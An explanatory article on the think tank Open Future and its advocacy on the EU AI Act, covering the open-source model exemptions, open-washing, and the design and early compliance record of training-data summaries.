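# Open Future: digital commons advocacy and open-source AI in the EU AI Act

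## Open Future and the European law it works on

Open Future is a European think tank that works on the digital commons, meaning digital resources such as software, data or content that a community produces, shares and governs together. Wikipedia is a familiar example. Much of its recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the AI Act, the European Union (EU) law that sets rules for AI released or sold in Europe. Open Future argued over how the law should treat open-source models and helped design the public summaries of training data that the law requires. It has also argued for AI under public control and for a way to pay for the shared knowledge that AI developers use.

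Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski founded Open Future in 2020 as a *stichting*, the Dutch legal form for a foundation, and launched it publicly on 5 March 2021. Its first stated aim, in *Press release* (2021), was stronger European advocacy for open access to knowledge and culture. Both founders worked on copyright before AI. In *About me*, Tarkowski recalls helping to start the Polish chapter of Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences for text, images and music, and later working through the five-year fight over the EU's Copyright Directive. Tarkowski sits on the Creative Commons board, and Keller is president of COMMUNIA, a Brussels network that campaigns for the public domain.

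Keller, Tarkowski and Zuzanna Warso run the daily work as co-directors. Open Future's *Transparency* page lists only the two founders on the legal executive board, and Martin Senftleben (chair) and Renata Avila on the supervisory board above it. Senftleben has also done research for the organisation he helps oversee. In 2024 Open Future published a study of share-alike licences that it had commissioned from him and a co-author, according to its *annual report 2024*.

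Open Future had six team members in 2025 and 1,289 newsletter subscribers at the end of that year, according to its *annual report 2025*. An organisation of that size works mostly through consultations and drafting groups run by others, and through joint papers. Open Future belongs to COMMUNIA, the UN-endorsed Digital Public Goods Alliance, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 45 civil-society groups.

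### The Paradox of Open

The founders marked the launch with an essay, *The Paradox of Open* (Keller and Tarkowski, 2021), that still explains most of the organisation's positions. It looks back on almost twenty years in the open movement, the loose alliance of people who promote open licences, open-source software and free access to research. Under an open licence, a copyright owner gives everybody permission in advance to copy a work and, usually, change it. In the early 2000s the movement expected such licences to weaken publishers' and software companies' control over information. Then a handful of platforms came to dominate the internet. Open licences cover those platforms too, and they have the computers, engineers and users to get more out of a free resource than anyone else can. The paradox is that openness can both check concentrated power and strengthen it.

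*Paradox of Open Redux* (2023), Keller and Tarkowski's follow-up for Open Future, reports that developers had put 100 million openly licensed photographs, a quarter of all that existed, into AI training datasets. Millions of the pictures showed people's faces, and developers used them to build face-recognition tools. The licences did not prevent this, because a copyright licence covers what the photographer allows, not the privacy of the person in the picture. Open advocates whom the two consulted said that the harm was real but was not a copyright problem. Keller and Tarkowski agreed, but concluded that the people who look after open licences and open platforms had to deal with the harm anyway.

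Their remedy is to add rules on top of openness. They would keep plain open access as the norm for much public, non-personal data and for publicly funded media. Where that is not enough, they want a community or institution to govern access, for instance through a data trust or data cooperative, which holds data on behalf of the people it concerns and decides who may use it. This sets Open Future apart from groups that defend open licences as such. Those groups ask whether everyone gets the same freedoms, and Open Future also asks who gains from the resource and who has a say over it. In *The Paradox of Open*, a short commentary on the essay, Stephen Downes notes the same shift, from justifying openness by the free choice of individual creators to justifying it by social goods. This shift helps explain why Open Future never asked for a full exemption for open-source models in the AI Act,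 and why it criticised the exemption that lawmakers adopted.

The essay drew criticism from both sides. In *Misunderestimating openness*, James Boyle, a legal scholar and friend of both founders, accepts that powerful companies gain from open resources but objects that the founders never consider whether those companies would gain less if every resource were proprietary. Boyle doubts they would, and expects large open datasets to matter a great deal for newcomers who want to compete in AI. If platform power is the problem, Boyle would use antitrust law, privacy law and rules that force services to work together, and would leave the open movement to its own work. Boyle also rejects the essay's remark that the copyright wars are almost over, since dominant firms still use copyright to keep rivals out.

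Balázs Bodó argues in the opposite direction in *Beyond the fetish of open*, another response that Open Future published. In Bodó's account, the ideology of the digital commons helped create the free resources that platforms turned into capital, with no duty to give anything back. Bodó suggests that it may be time to stop treating openness as a goal in itself.

Open Future's position lies between these two, and Boyle's objection is harder for it to answer. The 2023 follow-up keeps basic openness and adds governance in some cases, but gives no general rule for identifying them. It also concedes that there was little political room for a commons during the negotiations on the Data Act, an EU law on access to data. The right opposed duties to share data as interference with private property, and the left opposed them on data-protection grounds.

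### Who pays for the work

Open Future spent €622,158 in 2025, 87% of it on staff. That was its first year without a main sponsor. Arcadia, the charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin, had given it a grant of €1.05 million that ran from 2020 to 2024 and covered 70% of its budget in 2021 and 44% in 2024.

EU project money filled much of the gap. In 2025 the organisation received €162,222 for NGI Commons, a research project on how the EU can support digital commons, and €122,839 for CommonsDB, a registry of public-domain and openly licensed works. Together these made up about 45% of that year's income. The Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, supplied another €125,000 from a three-year grant of $300,000. It had earlier given €210,000 for 2021–2022. Open Future leads the policy work in NGI Commons, and in that EU-funded role it has published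 proposals for more EU spending on digital commons, its own field. Neither EU project exists to influence the AI Act.

Several smaller grants bear directly on the work in the later sections:

- The Mozilla Foundation gave $50,000 in 2024 for work on training-data transparency. Mozilla also co-wrote the resulting blueprint, Open Future's proposed form for the training-data summaries.
- The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, paid €35,000 for a white paper on public AI and published it jointly with Open Future in 2025.
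- The European AI & Society Fund supported work on the AI Act's copyright provisions in 2025. The transparency page puts this grant at €41,375 and the annual report at €46,375.
- AI Collaborative awarded €480,000 in 2025 for a multi-year study of how public and private investment shapes AI in the EU. The sum equals about three-quarters of a full year's spending.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon Web Services together contributed €45,000 towards workshops on opt-outs from AI training. The workshops dealt with the text and data mining (TDM) exception, the EU copyright rule that permits automated analysis of lawfully accessible works. Rightsholders can opt out unless the analysis is for scientific research. Open Future defends the exception as a good if imperfect basis for AI training, and the companies benefit from it. Open Future lists the contribution in its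 2024 annual report but not on its funders page.

None of this shows that a funder bought a conclusion. Open Future dates its copyright strategy to 2023, before the workshops began, and it has also pressed for disclosure of training data, which AI companies had reason to resist. The grants are a better guide to which subjects got staff time than to what Open Future concluded about them. Still, the Mozilla and Bertelsmann papers are each a joint product of Open Future and an organisation with its own agenda, so the funder's endorsement is not independent support. The developers' contribution is also relevant when assessing Open Future's case for keeping the TDM exception.

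### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models, and much of the dispute over open source depends on that distinction. A system is the application that people use. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), written for the Linux Foundation Europe, gives the legal definition as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is the trained component inside a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system powered by GPT models.

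The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what they do. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and attaches heavy duties to "high-risk" ones, such as certain systems for law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Makers of chatbots and synthetic media must tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves most other systems alone.

The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into their own products. The provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model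 has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Some openly licensed systems and models are exempt from some of these duties, as described in the next section.

The duties apply to the "provider", which is the person, company or public body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A provider doesn't have to charge money or be based in the EU, so a research institute that gives a model away can be one, as can a company in California or Hangzhou.

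The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises GPAI models and issues the official template for training-data summaries. According to Gao Ya (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

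These powers took effect a year after the duties, so for twelve months providers could breach the duties without risking a fine from the AI Office. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were late. The dates for GPAI models did not change.

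| Date | Step | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political deal | – |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | – |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers begin | No |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce those duties | No |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models released before 2 August 2025 must comply | No |
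| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as law enforcement | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |

The unofficial consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that the chapter on GPAI models applies from August 2025, except for the article on fines, which applies later. The regulation rewrites the transitional rule for older high-risk systems but does not change the neighbouring paragraph on older GPAI models. It would therefore have been a mistake for an AI company to postpone its training-data summary because of headlines about a delayed AI Act.

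The amendments also widened the AI Office's remit. It alone now supervises most systems that run on a GPAI model from the same company or corporate group, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A firm that builds a product on another company's open model will usually answer to a national authority. Many of those authorities were not ready. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

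The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the news site Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She would not say which companies had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

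## Setting the rules for open-source AI models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and had no rules on open-source development. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on the underlying models. This created a problem for people who give models away, because a volunteer group or university lab can't handle as much paperwork as a large company. But if the law exempts every open model, a large company can also be exempt by releasing its model under an open licence.

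### Parliament's draft and the joint paper

Two parliamentary committees adopted their version of the AI Act on 11 May 2023, and Keller analysed it the same day in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023). The draft exempted "AI components" under open licences, unless they were part of a prohibited or high-risk system or one that had to disclose it was AI. It also excluded foundation models, which the final Act calls GPAI models, from the exemption. Keller doubted that the exemption still covered much, because most useful systems contain a foundation model or interact with people. It might cover only components that do nothing on their own.

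Keller also objected that the duties the draft's Article 28b placed on foundation models were vague (the word "appropriate" appeared six times) and were the same for a service with millions of users as for code on a public website. The draft was also inconsistent. Article 28b covered models under open licences, but a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, stated that posting components on an open repository did not place them on the market. Keller proposed keeping open models inside the law with basic duties, and adding more for models that were commercial or deployed at scale.

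Open Future developed this idea with five partners: Hugging Face and GitHub, which host open models and code, EleutherAI and LAION, which build open models and datasets, and Creative Commons. Their position paper of July 2023, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (EleutherAI and partners), made five recommendations to the negotiators:

- define "AI components";
- confirm that developing open components together and posting them on public repositories does not bring developers under the Act;
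- create an AI Office that works with open-source developers;
- let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions;
- set proportionate requirements for foundation models.

The last recommendation set out the two tiers. All foundation models on the market or in service would have to meet baseline requirements on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The rest of Article 28b would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that passed a threshold set by the AI Office.

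The partners gave practical reasons for this split. A quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law. Open projects usually borrow computing clusters, and only a cluster's owner can measure the energy a training run uses. Article 28b also required providers to keep documentation for ten years, but a loose collaboration may have nobody to keep it. EleutherAI was itself a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

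Keller wrote in a 2023 Open Future post with the same title that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models. This is accurate, but the proposal would have come close to an exemption for volunteer groups that do nothing further with a model after uploading it. The partners wanted developers to be free to post components, including models, without this counting as market supply, and their baseline duties applied only to models on the market or in service. A model posted without charge would therefore have been free of even these basic duties until somebody deployed it or supplied it commercially.

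### What the Act exempts

The political deal of December 2023 created separate exemptions for open-source AI systems and models. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited under Article 5, or subject to disclosure duties under Article 50, as chatbots are. Osborne points out that the exemption therefore covers only minimal-risk systems, which have almost no duties anyway.

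The exemption for models has more effect. For an open-source model, Article 53(2) waives two of the four duties of GPAI providers: keeping technical documentation for the authorities and giving information to companies that build on the model. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters (the numerical values it learns in training, including its weights), its architecture and information on how to use it. Article 54(6) also exempts providers of such models outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the model exemption.

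The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

Models with systemic risk get no exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, this group can include models below the 10^25 compute threshold, because the Commission can designate those with equivalent capabilities or impact.

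### The "Frankenstein" objection

Within days of the deal, Keller responded in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). He welcomed the tiers but objected to the exemption for open models that lawmakers had added. Well-run open projects normally produce basic documentation, so the tiers alone left them enough room. With the exemption, an open model could be less transparent and less well documented than a closed one. Keller expected this to attract companies that wanted to avoid disclosure and would use open licences "while violating their spirit". He advised lawmakers to keep the exemption for systems and drop the one for models, but they kept both.

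Below the systemic-risk threshold, the provider of a closed model has to prepare a technical file for regulators and a guide for companies that build on the model, but doesn't have to make either public. An open provider can skip both but has to publish the weights, architecture and usage information. In its guidelines on GPAI models, the European Commission (2025) expects the usage information to cover inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating the model into a system, which is much of what the guide would contain.

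It does not replace the technical file, which an open provider does not have to keep. That file records how the provider trained and tested the model, what the evaluations found, and how much computing power and energy the model used. Outsiders can test open weights themselves, but they can't reconstruct the training process from the weights. Keller was right about this gap. The regulator may learn less about an open model than about a closed one, even though the public learns more.

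Keller's point about incentives is weaker. He called the waived duties relatively easy to meet, and a company is unlikely to release its weights just to avoid a little paperwork. A company with an embarrassing training record might gain more from the exemption, but it would still have to publish the training-data summary, and it would lose the exemption if its model were classified as a systemic risk.

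### Three releases under the rules

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the best guide to how the exemption works in practice. The three hypothetical releases below show the exemption's limits.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) of training data. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. A model half that size, trained on the same data, would take about 0.9 × 10^23, so its provider would usually have no obligations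 under Article 53.

Suppose the developer posts the 3-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. The guidelines treat a first upload to a public repository as placing the model on the market. The licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, so the developer has to provide only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version, but would lose the exemption if users had to buy support to get the model, or if it offered the model only on its own website and funded that site with advertising. Requiring users' personal data for anything except security also counts as payment. If another company turns the model into a chatbot, that company has the disclosure duty.

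If the licence requires companies with more than a certain number of monthly users to negotiate a separate agreement, the model does not qualify for the open-source exemptions under the guidelines. A ban on commercial use also disqualifies it. The developer must then meet the same obligations as the provider of a closed model of that size, even though anyone can download the weights.

A licence that forbids dangerous uses is harder to classify. One paragraph of the guidelines permits no limits on use except requirements to credit the author and share under the same terms, but another allows safety restrictions that are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A developer who relies on the second takes some legal risk.

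The last release, again under Apache 2.0, is a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category. Unless the argument succeeds, all the systemic-risk duties apply, from testing to cybersecurity. Some of these duties suit an open model badly. Protecting the weights from theft matters only until the provider publishes them, and a recall order would not reach copies already downloaded.

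| Duty | Small model, free licence | Same model, user cap | Open model above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for authorities | Waived | Required | Required |
| Information for companies building on it | Waived | Required | Required |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Waived | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required | Required |
| Training-data summary | Required | Required | Required |
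| Systemic-risk duties | None | None | Required |

People who adapt an open model usually do not have these duties. They become providers only if they change the model significantly, and the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Those who do become providers have to document only their changes.

### Open-washing and the meaning of open source

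Meta calls its Llama models open source, but their licences have included a cap on the number of users. In Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Tarkowski and Keller use Meta as their main example of open-washing, which means calling a model open source while withholding what others need to study, change or reuse it. They object to the limits on reuse and to Meta's silence about its training data. The Open Source Initiative makes the same accusation about Llama in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*.

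The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and in October 2024 it issued one for AI. According to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, the developer of an open-source AI system must share its weights, its training code and the code that built the dataset. The developer must also share the training data or, if that is impossible, enough detail for others to reproduce it.

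The dispute was mainly about that alternative. The OSI argued that many developers cannot share their data because of privacy and other concerns, and the developers it consulted said they did not need the data to modify a model. Campaigners for open data replied that a definition without open data was itself a form of open-washing. Open Future called the OSI's choice pragmatic but would have preferred several grades of openness. It wanted to keep the name "open source" for systems with open data and call the others "open weights". Open Future and the OSI also published a joint white paper on this question, *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Open Source Initiative).

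Open Future described the OSI definition as close to the AI Act's, because neither requires open training data. But the Act's exemption is easier to meet because, unlike the OSI definition, it does not require training code. The Commission may also accept safety restrictions on use, which the OSI rejects because its rules forbid discrimination between fields of activity. In the joint paper of 2023, Open Future and its partners praised BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,200 researchers worked on, as an example of open development. BLOOM's "responsible AI" licence restricts some uses, so it fails the OSI's definition, but a similar new model might qualify for the EU exemption.

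### Critics of the compromise

Some developers wanted lighter rules than the coalition did. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, proposed amendments in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* that would have applied Article 28b to an open model only if it was deployed in a high-risk system or intended for one. Other open models on the market would have had to follow only general principles such as human oversight and privacy. Stability AI argued that a researcher who shares a fine-tuned model should not face the same rules as a corporation that releases a powerful new one. The Commission's later test for modified models largely meets that concern. The proposal would have been difficult to apply because a general-purpose model has no fixed use when it is released. Regulators would have had to infer the developer's intentions from contracts,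 public statements and financial interests.

Other critics think the final Act harms open source. Kazeeva (2026) concludes in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that it discourages people from contributing to projects based in Europe, and that the lack of a precise definition rewards "openish" systems. The guidelines have since addressed much of the second problem for models, but they do not interpret the separate exemption for systems, where her criticism still applies. Kazeeva also reports the objection that a fixed compute threshold will catch a growing number of ordinary models as training gets cheaper. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

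*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) gives the most specific warning. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, but in their reading the exemption covers putting a model into service and not placing it on the market. Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to post their models, and doing so may end the protection. Two months after the paper, the Commission's guidelines listed repository uploads as market placement, which strengthens the warning. The Act defines market supply as a commercial activity, so a researcher can still argue that an upload doesn't qualify, and the guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

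### What the coalition can claim

| The coalition asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A definition of AI components | Given in a recital |
| No duties for posting on repositories | Posting is not in itself monetisation, but the Commission treats it as market placement |
| An AI Office open to developers | Office created; Parliament had already proposed it |
| Limited real-world testing for researchers | Allowed for high-risk AI only under special conditions |
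| Two tiers of duties for models | Adopted, but compute and capability trigger the upper tier, not commercial use |

Keller wrote in December 2023 that the Act's tiers were "very similar" to the coalition's. That is a fair description, but the similarity does not show that the paper caused the Act's structure. Parliament had written binding duties for foundation models before the paper appeared, and by Keller's account the negotiators argued until the end over whether to regulate the models or leave that to their developers. Even without the paper, that argument could have led to a compromise with light duties for most models and heavy ones for a few. The coalition's more distinctive requests, on commercial use and repositories, did not succeed, and neither did Open Future's advice to drop the model exemption.

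Open Future's case for having shaped the Act's tiers rests only on resemblance and timing. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has better evidence for a smaller success, a change to the Code of Practice, which is a voluntary set of rules that GPAI providers can follow to show compliance. Early drafts required developers to prohibit certain uses of their models. The OSI objected, saw no change in the second draft, and wrote to the chairs with several allies. The third draft, in March 2025, made usage policies optional and exempted open-source AI from having to prohibit certain downstream uses. Others may have pressed for the same change, but the OSI's objection was specific and the drafters changed the requirement it had objected to.

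## Designing and checking public summaries of training data

Every provider of a GPAI model must publish a summary of its training data, even if the open-source exemption releases it from other paperwork. Leading AI companies had stopped volunteering this information before the Act required it. OpenAI published the exact make-up of GPT-3's training data but nothing similar for GPT-4, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024).

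Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" that follows a template from the AI Office. Under Recital 107, the summary should list the main datasets, describe the other sources in prose, and help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights under EU law. But it should also be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The recital therefore discourages the detail an author would need to check whether a particular book was in the training data.

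### What Open Future proposed

Parliament wrote the duty into the Act after organisations of authors and other rightsholders demanded it. Without knowing what data a developer used, rightsholders can't check whether it kept to the TDM exception and respected their opt-outs.

The policy brief *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, June 2024) argued that the summary should serve many other people too. Maximilian Gahntz works for the Mozilla Foundation, which also funded some of Open Future's work on the subject. The brief starts with privacy. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people can ask a company to show, correct or delete their personal data, but first they need to know that the company has it. The brief argues that a model can do harm even if it never outputs personal data, because the European Court of Human Rights treats even the storage of data about someone's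 private life as an interference with their rights.

Researchers need to know what data a model was trained on to replicate an experiment or explain the model's biases. With this information, a company or public body that builds on a model could test it for discrimination more precisely, and speakers of smaller languages could find out whether the developer used any text in their language. Consumer groups could warn people about a model's likely errors. The brief also argues that secrecy harms competition, because it helps large developers win preferential deals with publishers and stops smaller ones from finding good data.

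The brief came with a blueprint for the template. The revised version of September 2024, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, has four parts:

- The overall size of the training data, in works and tokens, with the number of datasets and their size in gigabytes.
- A list of all datasets, each with its name, size, share of the total, owner or curator, subject, modality (text, image, audio, video or code), languages and purpose in training. For each one the developer also gives the source, the dates, the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and the legal basis for using personal data.
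- Steps taken to make the data diverse, with estimates of the proportions of languages, regions and other categories where feasible.
- Processing, including how the developer filtered, sampled and anonymised the data, how this changed it, and how people labelled it. If the developer used crowdworkers, it describes how it recruited them and what task it gave them.

The questions about sources are the most specific. For licensed material, the developer names the source and says whether the deal is exclusive. For material scraped from the web, the developer names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), explains how they chose which pages to visit, and gives a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality. The June version also included a question about whether an ethics board had reviewed the data. After a workshop with experts, the drafters dropped that question and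 added the one about crawler names.

### What the AI Office adopted

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The template keeps most of the blueprint's categories but requires much less information in each.

| Subject | Blueprint | Official template |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Totals in works, tokens and gigabytes | One of three ranges for each modality |
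| Datasets | All, with each one's share of the total | Public ones above 3% of the public data in a modality; private ones only if publicly known |
| Licensed data | Source, licence, exclusivity | Whether there are any licences, and for which modalities |
| Scraped sites | Top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality, weighted | Top 10% of all domains; for small and medium-sized firms, 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
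| AI-generated data | Methods | Names of the models that generated it |
| Processing | Filtering, sampling, anonymisation, labelling | Respect for opt-outs and removal of illegal content |

The size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other. The official template does require more than the blueprint in a few places. A developer that trained its model on the output of another company's model has to name that model. A large company also has to list more of the sites it scraped. If it scraped 5 million, it has to name 500,000, while under the blueprint it could have named 5%, or 100,000 for each modality.

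Warso reviewed the result in Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), and claimed influence on three points: the list of legitimate interests, the coverage of every training stage, and the categories of data source. The claim about training stages is the weakest, since Recital 107 already mentioned both "pre-training and training". The other two are stronger, because the sources in the template match the blueprint's almost one for one and the notice lists the same interests beyond copyright. The 2024 brief also called for researchers to be able to "critically evaluate the implications and limitations" of AI development, and the Commission's notice uses the same six words about AI models. Both documents describe a balance "while respecting the rights of all parties concerned", a phrase that isn't in the recital. More than 430 organisations and individuals answered the Commission's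 consultation, so others may have proposed the same categories, but the shared phrases make it likely that the drafters used the brief. Open Future has weaker evidence that it influenced the Act's tiers.

The Commission cites trade secrets as its reason for requiring less detail. For example, it requires little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. This is a fair answer to publishers, but it doesn't help researchers or rival developers, and a writer whose collecting society signed the deal may not know about it either. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists joined other media and creative groups in calling the template too weak.

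Open Future's answer on trade secrets is only partly convincing. The brief argued that they should not be a blanket excuse. In December 2025 Warso and Keller went further and argued that a properly completed summary would reveal no real secrets, because all the big developers train on more or less the same public data. If so, a list of websites reveals little. But developers who start from the same data must get their advantage from how they select, filter and mix it, and the blueprint had fields for all of that, including the cut-off points of filters. The Commission's caution is easier to defend for those fields than for the list of sites. The claim that a summary would reveal no secrets also conflicts somewhat with the brief's competition argument, since a list that contains no secrets can't help a smaller rival very much.

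### How one list can hide a modality

Warso's most specific complaint is about how scraped sites are listed. The blueprint called for a separate list for each modality, whereas the official template calls for the top 10% of all domains by amount of content scraped, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". The template doesn't explain what "representative" means, or whether to measure content in bytes, tokens or something else. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% requirement.

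Suppose, for example, that a developer scrapes 100 domains, so the top 10% is ten domains. The 100 consist of 60 text sites with about 1 gigabyte each, 30 image sites with about 50 gigabytes each, and 10 video sites with about 500 gigabytes each. Assume that a token of text takes up 4 bytes, that a half-megabyte image becomes 500 tokens, and that an hour of video takes up 1 gigabyte and becomes 100,000 tokens. Each text site then supplies about 250 million tokens, and each image or video site about 50 million.

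| Modality | Domains scraped | On one list ranked by bytes | On one list ranked by tokens | On separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Image | 30 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Video | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The merged list contains only video sites when ranked by bytes and only text sites when ranked by tokens. A photographer would learn nothing from either version, although the developer took images from 30 sites. Separate lists for text, images and video would also total ten names, so the developer would not have to disclose more sites.

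The AI Office would have good grounds to reject both merged lists as unrepresentative, but until it explains the phrase, a developer can choose whichever measure reveals least. Separate lists would still leave out the smallest nine in ten sites, such as a photographer's own portfolio. For those sites, the Commission only recommends that developers answer when a rightsholder asks whether they scraped a particular domain.

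Another gap in the list concerns Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that many developers use. The template treats it as a public dataset, so a developer has to name it but doesn't have to list the sites inside it. The domain list covers only what the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape on its behalf.

### Who has published a summary

In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Warso and Keller checked OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series, three of the first major releases under the new rules. They found a few sentences about training data in each model's documentation, but nothing resembling the official form. All three companies had acknowledged the duty to publish a summary by signing the Code of Practice. Warso and Keller suspected that each was waiting for another to go first, since the AI Office could not fine anyone until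 August 2026.

A more systematic check came from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, broke the template into 242 questions. They scored each answer 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly so and 0 if not, and gave the more important questions more weight. They then averaged the scores into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). In January 2026, after an extensive search, they had only five documents to grade.

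| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information. The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as the official summary. Microsoft had released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it did not have to publish a summary until August 2027.

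Gahntz co-wrote both this study and the blueprint, and Mozilla supported the research, so it is not an independent test of Open Future's case. The study grades summaries against the official template rather than the blueprint, which limits the problem. But it treats the template's optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who go further. This lowers the grade of a company that does only what the law requires, so a C doesn't mean that a company broke the law. A high grade also doesn't always mean that the public learned a lot. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

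The study weakens the objection that summaries are too much work. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, point out that small open-source teams managed the task, so well-funded labs can too. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scoring suggests the teams behind Apertus and SmolLM had no crawling of their own to report and could skip the longest field. Still, a company that runs a crawler knows which sites it visited, and counting the content from each should be routine.

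Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August, gave most of them grades around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The researchers had trouble finding some of the summaries, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page. Developers often named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they had used. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

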